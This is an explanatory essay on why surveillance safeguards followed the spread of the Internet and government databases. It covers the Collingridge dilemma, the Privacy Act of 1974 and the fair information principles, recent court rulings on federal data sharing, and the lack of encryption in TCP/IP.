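# Surveillance and the Internet: why safeguards came after deployment, and what that record suggests for AI and robotics

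## Why safeguards often come after a technology has spread

Internet surveillance is the monitoring of what people send, read, buy and do online, by governments, companies or anyone else with access to the machines. It is called mass surveillance when it covers all or much of a population without prior suspicion of each person. The Internet, the web and the databases behind them were in wide use before engineers or legislators had put many limits on using them for surveillance. Most of today's limits are retrofits, meaning safeguards added after the technology had spread. Scholars of technology have long tried to explain why safeguards come late, and some now look to this history for guidance on artificial intelligence and robots.

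A safeguard is a technical feature, legal rule or institution that makes a given misuse of a technology harder, punishable or visible. The postal system has all three kinds. A sealed envelope is a technical safeguard because steaming it open takes effort and often leaves marks. A law against opening other people's mail is a legal safeguard that deters snooping through the threat of punishment. An inspectorate that audits sorting offices and hears complaints is an institutional safeguard that allows someone other than the postal workers to discover misuse. Each is weak alone. A law does little against snooping that nobody can detect, and an inspector with no rule to enforce can only report what they find.

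### How data crosses the Internet

To send a photograph, a computer first cuts it into packets, small blocks of data that each carry the numerical addresses of the sender and receiver. It sends the packets to a router, a machine that reads each packet's destination address and passes the packet to another router closer to that destination. A packet may pass through a dozen or more routers, often owned by several companies and sometimes located in several countries, before the receiving computer puts the pieces back in order.

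Every relay has to hold a packet in memory briefly to forward it, so whoever runs the relay can keep a copy. The original still arrives, and neither the sender nor the recipient can tell that it was copied. Encryption in transit scrambles the data between two machines so that those who carry it cannot read it, which removes most of the copy's usefulness. But the addresses must stay readable for relays to forward the packet, so an operator can still record which machine contacted which, and when. This information about a communication, as opposed to its content, is called metadata.

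### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of why control comes late is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harms exist or are coming, and must have the power to change the technology. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, nobody knows enough about the consequences to justify restrictions. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as the book puts it in a 1980 passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

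Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how cars were designed or used, but nobody could have predicted the scale of the air pollution that followed, or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the problems were obvious but hard to fix quickly. Collingridge called the process that made them hard to fix entrenchment. Other technologies grow up around the first one and come to depend on it, as do people, so changing one technology means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, puts more weight on people's role in entrenchment, arguing that by the time regulators arrive, a product in use has gathered economic and political interests committed to its continued growth.

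How much does the information problem really explain? Less than its fame suggests, on two grounds. Croy objected that foresight comes in degrees. The car of 1908 may have been a leap into the dark, but the electric car of 1990 was not, because by then people had eighty years of experience with cars. The UCLA article makes a sharper distinction, between a new technology and a new way of doing harm. A factory may use a process that nobody has seen before and still emit a pollutant that chemists understand perfectly well, and most of the successes in environmental regulation since the 1970s were of this sort. (They were often late all the same: dirty cars went on the road by the million before anyone cleaned them up.)

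Surveillance poses both kinds of risk. People were opening letters and tapping telephones long before computers exchanged packets, so the risk of someone reading messages in transit was already familiar. Databases are a harder case. The same article classes risks as difficult when they depend on how people later choose to use a versatile capability, because the harm then depends on a long chain of human decisions and the place to intervene shifts from the device to its users. For example, a file of names and addresses kept to pay pensions can be harmless or dangerous depending on who later gains access to it.

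Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, examine the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and remark that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. That makes the dilemma difficult to test, since a defender can always say that a successful intervention must have come early enough. It works better as a description of a common predicament than as a law.

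Collingridge did not think the predicament hopeless either, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) points out. In his book, he advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at small cost. Croy's reply raises a problem for this advice. Keeping a system easy to correct costs money, and a developer who truly cannot foresee the harm cannot estimate how much to spend on this. If nobody in 1908 could anticipate smog, nobody could price the equipment to monitor it. The advice therefore requires at least a little of the foresight that the dilemma denies, though developers usually have a little in practice.

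### The pacing problem and path dependence

The Collingridge dilemma is often discussed alongside the pacing problem, the tendency of law and institutions to change more slowly than the technology they govern. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) treats the pacing problem as compounding the dilemma. The two are separate, though, because a legislature can understand a harm completely and still need ten years to pass a bill, by which time the product has changed. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) applies the argument to AI in robots and other physical machines. Its central question is whether states can build the capacity to see what is happening, secure compliance and adjust in time. Carvão and colleagues also recognise a risk in moving quickly, since detailed rules for a young technology can fix early assumptions in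 law. Slowness alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone was negligent.

Path dependence is the way early choices persist because later systems, habits and businesses build on them. The political theorist Langdon Winner gave a strong version of this idea in 1980, writing that choices become fixed in equipment, investment and social habit until "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes" (quoted in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, 2026). When a past choice rules out the alternatives entirely, this is usually called lock-in, which *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines as a stricter form of path dependence.

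*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, gives an economic explanation for why safeguards come late in software and networks. A network becomes more valuable to each user as others join. The first copy of a program costs a great deal to produce, and further copies cost almost nothing. Moving to a rival product is expensive. All three push a market towards one dominant supplier, so a firm gains a lot by arriving first. To do that, it must win over the developers who write programs for its platform, and compulsory security makes their work harder. Anderson summarised the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considered it perfectly rational in many such markets.

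This finding complicates the simple version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change early on. That is true for an engineer designing a system, but for a firm racing to build a network, the early period is the worst time to add anything that slows adoption. By version 3, customers and developers have built on version 1, which makes it harder to change. A safeguard can therefore be missing at the start even when everyone involved knows what it would be for.

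### Four explanations for a missing safeguard

Accounts of the Internet tend to conclude too quickly that safeguards were missing because nobody could have foreseen the harm. The think tank Demos Helsinki, for instance, uses the Internet as its main illustration of the Collingridge dilemma and says that governments and the public could not possibly have anticipated later problems such as disinformation. That may be true of disinformation, but whether it is true of surveillance has to be settled from documents, and there are at least three other possible explanations for the missing safeguards.

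A single dated warning can disprove the claim that safeguards came late because nobody foresaw the misuse, which is known as the information problem. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* opens with a warning from 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust consisted of sharp, glass-like particles and did injury wherever it hung in the air of a room. The British government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998. According to the second volume (2013), people had often ignored clear evidence of hazards in the cases it studied. These collections cannot show how many early warnings were false alarms, because their editors chose hazards that turned out to be real.

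Knowledge can also exist without reaching anyone who could use it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) gives the example of a data engineer who adds a step that converts addresses into map locations. The step lets the make-up of each neighbourhood affect people's risk scores, but the engineer treats it as routine data preparation and nobody responsible for fairness hears of it. The organisation does not foresee the harm, even though one of its employees has all the information needed to do so.

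**Someone else would bear the harm.** In these cases, the people who could reduce a risk see it but have no reason to spend money on it. Anderson compares how countries handled cash-machine fraud. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less of it and spent less on security. The technology was much the same, and Anderson stresses the difference in who paid. In a later piece, *The Threat*, Anderson writes that things break when Alice guards a system and Bob pays for its failure.

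Timing makes this worse. As the European Environment Agency observed, the costs of prevention are usually tangible and short-term, and it is clear who has to pay them, whereas the harm from doing nothing is vaguer, comes later and is spread over many people. Loss of privacy is a fairly good example of such harm.

**An influential party wanted the security flaw left in place.** Anderson asks the reader to imagine running an American intelligence agency that has just found a flaw in Windows. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would allow operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency would get credit for its successful operations, and its superiors would probably never learn of foreign successes against Americans. This thought experiment proves nothing about any real agency, but it shows how an organisation with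 a duty to protect people can have a motive to leave them exposed. Companies can be in the same position. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that firms with a concentrated stake in a rule will influence it more than a dispersed public can. Carvão and colleagues include his argument among the standard objections to regulation.

**Authority to require the safeguard was often divided.** A network that crosses borders and has thousands of owners may have no one who can require a safeguard, but this is true less often than it sounds. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, argues that power is seldom absent, but that those who have it hold different kinds and may have little incentive to use them towards a common end. For example, a standards body can publish a specification but cannot compel anyone to adopt it, while a legislature can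 compel adoption within its borders but may not know what to require.

Different records bear on each explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresaw the misuse | Papers, hearings and press of the period discuss other risks and never this one | A dated warning, especially one in the builders' own files |
| Someone else would bear the harm | The builders knew and paid nothing; safeguards appear where the law moves the cost onto them | The builders suffered the losses themselves and still did nothing |
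| A party with influence wanted the opening | Lobbying, votes or private requests against a specific safeguard | The party only made use of a gap it had no part in creating or keeping |
| Nobody had authority | No law or charter gave any body the power; a regulator tried and a court stopped it | A body held the power and left it unused |

Indifference and intent are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both leave the same gap. One useful test is to offer the safeguard at no cost to the party in question. An indifferent party will accept it, but one that wants the gap will find objections. More than one explanation can also apply, either at once or in succession. A gap may begin as an oversight and last for twenty years because someone has come to rely on it, and that party may also be why no regulator has the power to close it.

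The Collingridge dilemma in its usual form covers the first explanation and the difficulty of changing a technology late. It doesn't explain cases where people foresaw a harm and left it to others, or where somebody defended the opening that allowed it. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument, which identifies several other obstacles. Competition can narrow the range of options until rivals are all improving the same design. Experts can grow dogmatic serving the large organisations that commission them. Big, capital-intensive systems with long lead times are slow and expensive to correct.

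### Five questions for each case

Five questions help identify the evidence needed from any particular history. The first is who foresaw the misuse, and whether they told anyone with influence. The second is who could have built or required the safeguard at the time. If someone can be named, the claim that nobody had authority is wrong. The third is why they did not do it. Documents from the time are better evidence on this than participants' later recollections, since "we had no idea" is more comfortable to remember than "it wasn't our problem". The fourth is what event finally brought the safeguard, or brought it early. A scandal, a leak, a court ruling and a fall in the price of computing each remove a different obstacle, so the event suggests what the obstacle was. The fifth is what the safeguard left open. A rule may bind government departments but not companies, and encryption may hide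 a message's content but not its metadata.

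## Government databanks and the Privacy Act of 1974

Congress was arguing about computerised surveillance before the Internet existed, and the argument began with economists who wanted better data. By the early 1960s federal agencies had moved many of their files onto punched cards and magnetic tape, but researchers studying poverty or employment often could not find out what data the government held. The Social Science Research Council, an academic body, asked a committee led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles to study the problem. According to *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013), a history of the episode, the committee counted 20 statistical agencies with over 600 major data sets, held on about 100 million cards and 30,000 tapes. In April 1965 it recommended a National Data Center that would collect and preserve the tapes and serve researchers.

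Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the President's Bureau of the Budget, backed the plan that December and expanded it. He cared more about matching records across files than about storing the tapes in one place. To learn whether job training raises earnings, for example, a researcher has to join each person's training record to their tax record. But if the joined record still has the person's name on it, it begins to form a dossier on them.

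### The hearings of 1966

Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey congressman, chaired House hearings on the proposal in July 1966. Time magazine's report on the hearings described critics' picture of a "computerized fact vampire" that would feed on the files of some 20 government bureaus. *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, in The MIT Press Reader, quotes Gallagher's opening remark that "the computer neither forgives nor forgets". He accepted that the planners did not want to compile dossiers, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". This is usually called function creep, the use of a system or dataset beyond its original purpose.

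Other people saw different parts of the danger. The writer Vance Packard told the House subcommittee that an American Big Brother might turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency" with no lust for power at all. Michael Hamilton, a canon of Washington Cathedral, said in a sermon that September that no set of safeguards could be absolutely safe, because a later ruler might gain control of the system and dismantle them. (Hamilton still thought the country should go ahead, cautiously.)

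According to Kraus, the planners could not explain how their centre would differ from a system for compiling dossiers. Dunn wrote in a memo that he did not have "the foggiest idea" what had set off the controversy, and later called his scant treatment of privacy "a gigantic oversight". His excuse was that he had been writing for government statisticians, who took confidentiality for granted. This is believable, since the Census Bureau had a good record of keeping people's answers secret, but it also means that the people who best understood the data had not thought about what others might do with it.

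The centre's supporters improved their case. In 1967 the Budget Bureau promised that the centre would hold only summaries and samples, and Ruggles argued that combining files could sometimes protect people better than leaving them scattered. But when Raymond Bowman, the bureau's head of statistics, began drafting a bill late that year, he admitted that he did not know how to build privacy protection into the computer system or the law. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended delaying the centre until someone knew how to do this. By 1970 the budget office had stopped working on the centre.

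Congress had stopped one central collection of records, but agencies kept their separate files. A 1966 Senate survey had found that the federal government held more than three billion records on individuals. In 1968 *Look* magazine pointed out that if agencies could match each other's files, the country would in effect have a data centre, even if nobody founded one. At the time, the Census Bureau said that it could not match most government records and that matching the rest would be very expensive. This expense also protected people, but it fell as computers improved.

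### What Westin and Baker found

Most of the alarm in 1966 rested on prediction. Alan Westin, a professor of law and government at Columbia University, and the sociologist Michael Baker then studied how organisations were actually using computers. Their three-year study for the National Academy of Sciences was published as *Databanks in a Free Society* in 1972, and Westin summarised it in the magazine Computers and Automation (1973). Staff visited 55 of the organisations most advanced in computerisation, including the Social Security Administration, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, the Bank of America and a credit bureau. They also collected documents on systems at more than 500 organisations and received over 1,500 replies to a postal survey. They wrote detailed profiles of 14 of the organisations, comparing record-keeping before and after computerisation. Gallagher, Dunn and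 Ruggles sat on the study's advisory group.

They found much less change than the public feared. Organisations had mostly kept their old rules when they moved records to computers, including their rules on whether people could inspect their files. The most sensitive material was still in paper folders. Nobody had achieved the "total" consolidation of files that some managers had announced in the 1960s, and Westin blamed those managers' boasts for part of the public's alarm.

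Site visits are limited evidence, since an organisation with something to hide can refuse them or tidy up first. Still, the study gives a reasonable picture of how little had changed by then. Westin and Baker nevertheless forecast that computers would make it easier and cheaper for organisations to share data, and urged lawmakers to set clear legal limits on sharing within about five years. They wanted people to have a right to see almost any government file about themselves, and they wanted limits on employers' use of arrest records and on the spread of the Social Security number. They also thought that exaggerating the extent of surveillance was itself harmful, because people who believe that total surveillance has already arrived may stop fighting it.

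This fits Collingridge's dilemma poorly. In 1972 the technology was still easy to change, and researchers had a decent idea of what was coming.

### The five principles

Elliot Richardson, then Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), appointed a committee on the same subject. Its chairman by the end was Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a computer specialist who had also warned about the security of networked machines. Many of its members, probably most, felt no urgency when they first met in the spring of 1972, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. The HEW report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), set out five principles of fair information practice. To see what each one requires, suppose a man applies for a disability benefit and gives the agency his address, his earnings and a doctor's report.

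1. No organisation may keep a system of personal data whose very existence is secret. The agency publishes a yearly notice that describes the system, the kinds of data in it and the kinds of people who use it, so the man knows that there is a file to ask about.
2. People must be able to find out what a record says about them and how organisations use it. The man can ask for a copy in a form he can understand, and for the names of everyone who has received the data.
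3. People must be able to prevent information they gave for one purpose from serving another without their consent. The man supplied the doctor's report to show that he cannot work. If an office that issues professional licences wants to see it, the agency has to ask him first.
4. People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves. If the file lists wages from a job that the man left in March, he can contest the entry. If the agency disagrees with him, it must note his objection and include it whenever it passes the disputed data on.
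5. Anyone who holds personal data must make sure that it is reliable enough for its intended use and take precautions against misuse. The agency checks that the wages are current before cutting the man's payment, and it logs every access to the file.

The committee wanted Congress to turn these principles into a code covering every automated personal data system in the country, including those of private companies. Violations would carry criminal penalties, and courts could issue injunctions. Victims could sue, alone or as a class, for actual, punitive and liquidated damages. Liquidated damages are a sum fixed in advance, so victims need not prove the size of their loss. The committee also opposed turning the Social Security number into a universal identifier, and it saw a good case for discouraging agencies from linking records at all until strong safeguards were working.

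In the chapter *Safeguards for Privacy*, the committee considered a federal agency that would license every system, but decided that licensing would be too complicated and costly, might block useful applications and probably lacked public support. It relied on the courts instead. Yet the same chapter gives good reasons why people seldom sue over records. A person refused a loan or a job may never discover that a file was the cause, and few can afford to sue a large organisation when the provable loss is small. The generous damages were supposed to overcome this, so the plan depended heavily on Congress keeping them.

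### What Congress kept and what it left out

Watergate led to the Privacy Act of 1974. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* records hearings on a bill sponsored by Senators Ervin, Percy, Muskie and Ribicoff. The hearings took place in June 1974, less than two months before President Nixon resigned. President Ford signed the Act on December 31. The *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* lists the HEW report among the more significant influences on the Act.

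Much of the committee's report survived in the Act. Creative Computing (1976) explained that a federal agency asking for personal information now had to give its legal authority, say whether answering was voluntary and explain how it would use the answers. People could inspect and copy their records and have errors corrected. The Act went further than the committee had proposed by covering files on cards as well as in computers. In most other respects it was narrower or weaker than the committee's code and Sweden's Data Act of 1973, the first national data-protection law.

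| | The committee's code | US Privacy Act, 1974 | Sweden's Data Act, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any organisation with an automated personal data system | Federal agencies | Public bodies and companies with computerised personal files |
| Who approves a new use of the data | The person concerned, unless the use falls within the stated purpose as that person reasonably understood it | Often the agency itself, by publishing a "routine use" | A Data Inspection Board, through the permits it issues |
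| Who enforces the rules | Courts | Courts, with guidance to agencies from the President's budget office | The Board, and courts |

The Senate's bill would have created a permanent privacy commission. The House bill had none, Ford opposed the idea, and the two chambers settled on a temporary commission that could study and advise, with private companies among its subjects. It reported in 1977, and Congress never extended the Act to business. *The MIT Press Reader* traces this gap to the hearings of 1966, where legislators treated the centralised state as the main threat and paid too little attention to dangers elsewhere. Watergate must have strengthened that habit. Because the Act does not cover business, agencies can now go to data brokers, companies that gather and sell personal information, and buy much of what they might struggle to collect themselves.

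The routine-use exemption did more damage inside government. The Act forbids an agency to disclose a record without the person's written consent, but one exception allows any routine use, meaning a use "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". The agency drafts its own list of such uses and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. The committee's test was what the man with the disability claim had reasonably understood when he handed over the doctor's report. Under the Act, the agency decides which uses are compatible, and he finds out if he reads the Federal Register. A judge can reject the agency's interpretation, but only after somebody sues.

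Suing under the Privacy Act turned out to be of limited use. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, told the Social Security Administration that he had HIV when he applied for disability benefits. Years later the agency gave his records to the Department of Transportation as part of a joint search for pilots who had hidden medical conditions. Cooper had hidden his condition from the aviation authorities, and pleaded guilty to doing so. He then sued over the disclosure, and a trial judge agreed that the agencies had broken the Act. But in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that he could recover nothing for his distress, because the Act's "actual damages" meant financial loss. The Court had already held in 2004 that a victim must prove actual damages to receive even the Act's minimum award of $1,000. Without the liquidated and punitive damages that the committee had asked for, most victims of a leak have little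 reason to go to court.

European legislators made different choices at about the same time. The German state of Hesse passed the first data-protection law in 1970. It covered the state's own administration and created a commissioner to oversee it. France followed in 1978, after the press exposed a plan to link government files through a national identity number. Its law applied to companies as well as the state and set up a permanent authority. The HEW committee was partly right about the burden of licensing, since Sweden cut back its permit system in the 1980s. But Sweden kept the Board, which suggests that the Americans could have rejected licensing without also rejecting supervision.

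The Privacy Act's main defects were therefore in its terms rather than its timing. Congress passed it before most people had ever used a computer, and had a detailed proposal to work from. But the Act covered only some of the government's sources of data, let agencies approve many of their own exceptions, and gave no one the permanent job of checking compliance.

### Merging the files in 2025 and 2026

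The Act's hardest test came after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. On his first day he created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), led by Elon Musk, and ordered agencies to give it access to their unclassified records and computer systems. In March he ordered agencies to break down "information silos" by sharing unclassified records with one another. *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, describes three waves of consolidation: DOGE's access, then sharing with the immigration enforcement agency ICE, then attempts to use federal data to purge state voter rolls.

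The government's main argument for linking its databases was fraud. "These databases don't talk to each other," Musk told Fox News in February 2025, calling this the biggest vulnerability (quoted in *Judge*, Rogelberg's 2026 report for *Fortune*). The argument has some merit, since an office that pays pensions cannot tell that a pensioner has died unless the death record reaches it. It is also as old as the safeguards. Caspar Weinberger, who succeeded Richardson at HEW, explained in his foreword to the 1973 report that the department wanted accurate central records to rid the welfare rolls of ineligible claims and overpayments. The second argument was immigration enforcement. If an agency already has the address of someone the law requires the government to remove, officials see no good reason to keep it from the officers looking for that person.

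In *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information*, Guariglia and Trujillo (2025) find the efficiency argument dubious and warn of a single searchable database, perhaps one that officials could query with AI. Other critics cited by Rogelberg worried about engineers without clearances keeping sensitive files on their own devices, and about hackers, for whom one merged database is a better target than many separate ones. Gallagher's 1967 list of threats already included misuse by people working with the data and misuse through remote access.

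The clearest ruling under the Privacy Act concerns the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants, including background checks, medical files and bank details. In January 2025 OPM began giving DOGE staff access to these records, and unions sued. On 20 October 2026 Judge Denise Cote held that OPM had broken two provisions of the Act, one restricting disclosure between agencies and one requiring agencies to keep records secure. The government had argued that DOGE needed the data to modernise the workforce. According to Rogelberg, Cote replied that earlier modernisation projects had managed without such access, and that officials had never connected the data to the work DOGE's staff were doing. She wrote that the government's lawyers "barely defend its legality" and argued mainly that the case no longer mattered.

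The ruling was a clear win for the employees, but it came 21 months after the access began. Trujillo (2026) writes in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* that many of the DOGE staff had left the government by then and that OPM had withdrawn their access. EFF had taken the unions' side. Cote left the remedy for later. A court can order an agency to close an account or delete a file, but it is much harder to find out what people learned or copied while they had access.

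A federal judge in Maryland restricted DOGE's access to Social Security records in the spring of 2025. The Supreme Court lifted the restriction that June while the case continued, so DOGE staff could use the records before any court had issued a final ruling on whether their access was lawful.

Immigration cases were decided largely under other laws, partly because the Privacy Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents. For many of the people ICE was looking for, protection depended on which agency held their address. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to let immigration officers request taxpayers' addresses from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). One judge refused to block the agreement in May, but another halted the sharing in November under the tax-secrecy statute, which is much stricter than the Privacy Act. In August 2025 a California judge temporarily barred the use of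 Medicaid health-insurance data from 20 states for immigration enforcement, but decided in December that the government could share basic details such as addresses.

### Proposals to repair the Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked for ideas on updating the Act in March 2025, and her office published a 68-page plan, *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, in February 2026. According to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker unveils plan for sweeping overhaul of Privacy Act*, its main argument is that the Act's structure leaves it unable to protect people in an era of cloud computing, data brokers and AI. In it, Trahan objects in particular to immigration authorities merging their own surveillance data with records from the IRS, the Social Security Administration and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid.

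New America's *Rep. Trahan Publishes Blueprint for Updating the Privacy Act, Reflecting OTI's Recommendations* (2026) reports that the plan proposes, among other things, that agencies adopt privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods of using data that reveal as little of it as possible. For example, a pension office could ask a death registry whether a claimant had died and get only a yes or no. That would address much of the fraud argument without merging the files. It would help less against an administration that wanted the files merged, which was Canon Hamilton's point in 1966.

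Some states are now working on privacy rules for companies, which Congress left out of the 1974 Act. The Massachusetts Senate has passed one such bill. In *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, a paper for the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, Epstein (2026) supports the bill partly as a way to keep commercial data from federal agencies. But a state cannot change the rules for those agencies themselves. In *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, Bloch-Wehba (2026) calls for the Privacy Act to have wider coverage and independent oversight, 52 years after Congress dropped the Senate's plan for a permanent commission.

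## Internet protocols built without encryption

The Privacy Act covered records in government files. In the same years, researchers funded by the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) were writing the rules computers would use to exchange data. ARPA's first network, the ARPANET, linked four computers in 1969. In 1973 Vint Cerf of Stanford University and Robert Kahn of ARPA worked out how to connect it to radio and satellite networks. Their design became TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that still carries nearly all Internet traffic.

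The Internet Protocol (IP) handles packet addressing. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which runs on the computers at either end, numbers the data, acknowledges what arrives and resends whatever goes missing. Neither protocol encrypts anything, so people logging in to a distant computer sent their passwords as readable text past every relay on the way. They also don't verify the sender's identity. The sending computer fills in its own address, and a dishonest operator can fill in someone else's. ARPA switched its network over to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983 with neither problem fixed.

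### Seven goals in order

The best statement of what the designers wanted is by David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who helped lead the protocol work in the 1980s. The overriding aim, wrote Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, was to connect networks that already existed. Below that came seven goals, in order of importance:

1. Communication must continue when networks or gateways (the early name for routers) fail.
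2. The Internet must support several types of service, such as file transfer and live speech.
3. It must work over many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations must be able to manage their own parts of it.
5. It must be cost-effective.
6. Attaching a computer must take little effort.
7. It must be possible to account for the resources people use.

Nothing on Clark's list of goals for the Internet concerns keeping messages secret or proving who sent them. The closest is accountability, which meant tracking who used how much capacity. It came last because an army at war cares more about having communication lines than about billing for them. In a commentary added in 2013, Clark noted that the word "security" was missing from the list and called this "somewhat odd". The paper assumed a hostile military setting, but nothing in its discussion of failures suggested that someone might cause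 them on purpose. Clark put security first in a list of goals for a possible new Internet, drawn up in about 2008.

Clark was writing 15 years after the design began, so the list is partly a reconstruction, but ARPA's own tests fit it well. In *An Interview with Vinton Cerf* (O'Neill, 1990), Cerf described one series with the Strategic Air Command in which aircraft carrying radios reconnected pieces of a network that a simulated nuclear attack had split apart. The scenario had the enemy cutting the lines but not eavesdropping on them.

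Two of the goals, surviving failures and working over any network, made encryption harder. Gateways kept no record of the conversations passing through them so that the system could survive failures. Packets could therefore take different routes and arrive in any order, but the encryption machines of the day needed one continuous stream. The design also required very little of each network, because an extra requirement would have meant new engineering for every network that joined. This same simplicity allowed encryption to be added later. A gateway can forward a packet without reading its contents, so two computers can encrypt the contents between themselves without anyone changing the gateways.

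### Warnings from 1967 to 1976

Willis Ware, the Rand specialist who later chaired the HEW committee, presented *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* at a computer conference in Atlantic City in April 1967, before the ARPANET existed. Ware (1967) warned that ordinary wiretapping would work on the lines between a shared computer and its distant users. The military had suitable encryption equipment and an agency responsible for it, but civilian users generally could not get such equipment. Ware asked whether the telephone companies should develop some, or whether the computer itself could encode messages before sending them. He expected networks to cross borders, and wondered whether a foreign government's professionals would one day work on breaking into them. He also told designers not to count on users' good will, since the users of a shared civilian network might answer to no common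 authority.

This is a fair description of the Internet 30 years later. But at the same conference, Petersen and Turn (1967), in *System Implications of Information Privacy*, judged that engineers could probably build protection at a cost proportional to the amount wanted.

ARPA had the warning in its own files. It organised a task force on computer security in October 1967, according to the foreword to the task force's report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970). The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon advisory body that oversaw the work, conceded that the report contained only information available in a well-stocked technical library. The Pentagon still kept it classified for nine years, Ware (2000) recalled. Civilian engineers could at least read *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls* (Ware, 1970), a separate paper that listed encryption or physical protection of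 the circuits among five necessary safeguards. In it, Ware urged people to settle on safeguards before data banks "proliferate widely and without control".

The ARPANET became a political issue in June 1975, when Ford Rowan, a correspondent for NBC News, reported that the Army had used the network to move intelligence files on civilian protesters. The Army had collected the files in the late 1960s and was supposed to have destroyed them after Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, exposed the programme in 1970. Senator John Tunney of California opened hearings on surveillance technology that month, and the Defense Department denied that the files had travelled over the ARPANET. Even if Rowan was right, encryption in transit would not have helped the protesters, because both the sender and the receiver would have been authorised. It would have hidden the transfer from everyone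 else. The protesters needed a rule against the transfer and a log that would expose it.

Studies of computer crime also drew attention to risks other than wiretapping. In April 1976 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, published a survey of 69 computer-related crimes in federal programmes, with losses of more than $2 million. Most were simple frauds made easy by weak office controls. Ware (1980) wrote in *Security and Privacy in the 80s* that progress had been very slow into the 1970s outside a few defence installations, and that businesses began to worry only after fires, bombings and sprinklers had damaged computers.

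Ware foresaw interception in 1967, and the agency that paid for the network commissioned a study of computer security that year, so the claim that nobody foresaw interception is wrong. It is fairer to say that nobody expected so many strangers to use the network one day.

### What Vint Cerf has said

Interviewers have asked Cerf about the lack of encryption for decades, and the emphasis of his answers has shifted. In 1990 he told O'Neill that when he joined ARPA in 1976, his "single-minded goal was to get the Internet system up and running". He was also managing ARPA's network security projects at the time.

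In Scientific American's *Vint Cerf* (2009), Cerf said that the only cryptography available to the designers in 1973 was classified. He said he was already working on a secured version of the Internet with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and makes the US government's codes. That version was also classified, "so I couldn't tell my friends about it". He also said businesses didn't care about security because they did not yet depend on the network. In 2013, he told the physicist Markus Pössel, for Scientific American's *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*, that the NSA work began in 1975. He gave about the same date in 2023, so 1973 was probably a slip.

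Cerf's best-known remark comes from a video interview in April 2014. He said that if he had had today's cryptography, "I would absolutely have used it". The technology forum Slashdot discussed the interview under a headline suggesting that TCP/IP might have been secure from the start if not for the NSA. A commenter there quoted Cerf's own words, which were milder. He said that he had led a "schizoid existence", working on a secret version that he could not discuss at Stanford.

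Cerf gave a different emphasis in a January 2019 Business Insider interview, carried by the South China Morning Post. After five years on the project he wanted to see it work, and stopping to add public-key cryptography would not have "aided my sense of urgency". Even with hindsight, he doubted that building in security at launch would have been a good idea, because the early users were mostly students who might have lost their keys and locked themselves out. Security, he said, "is retrofittable into the internet". He gave the lawyer Boris Feldman much the same account in 2023, recalling in Feldman's *Turing with Vint and Whit* that he had thought "why don't we wait", because it was clear that encryption could be added later.

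The two positions on whether he would have used it are compatible if "today's cryptography" includes software that handles keys automatically. People who visit a secure website now never see a key, whereas a student in 1980 would have had to look after one.

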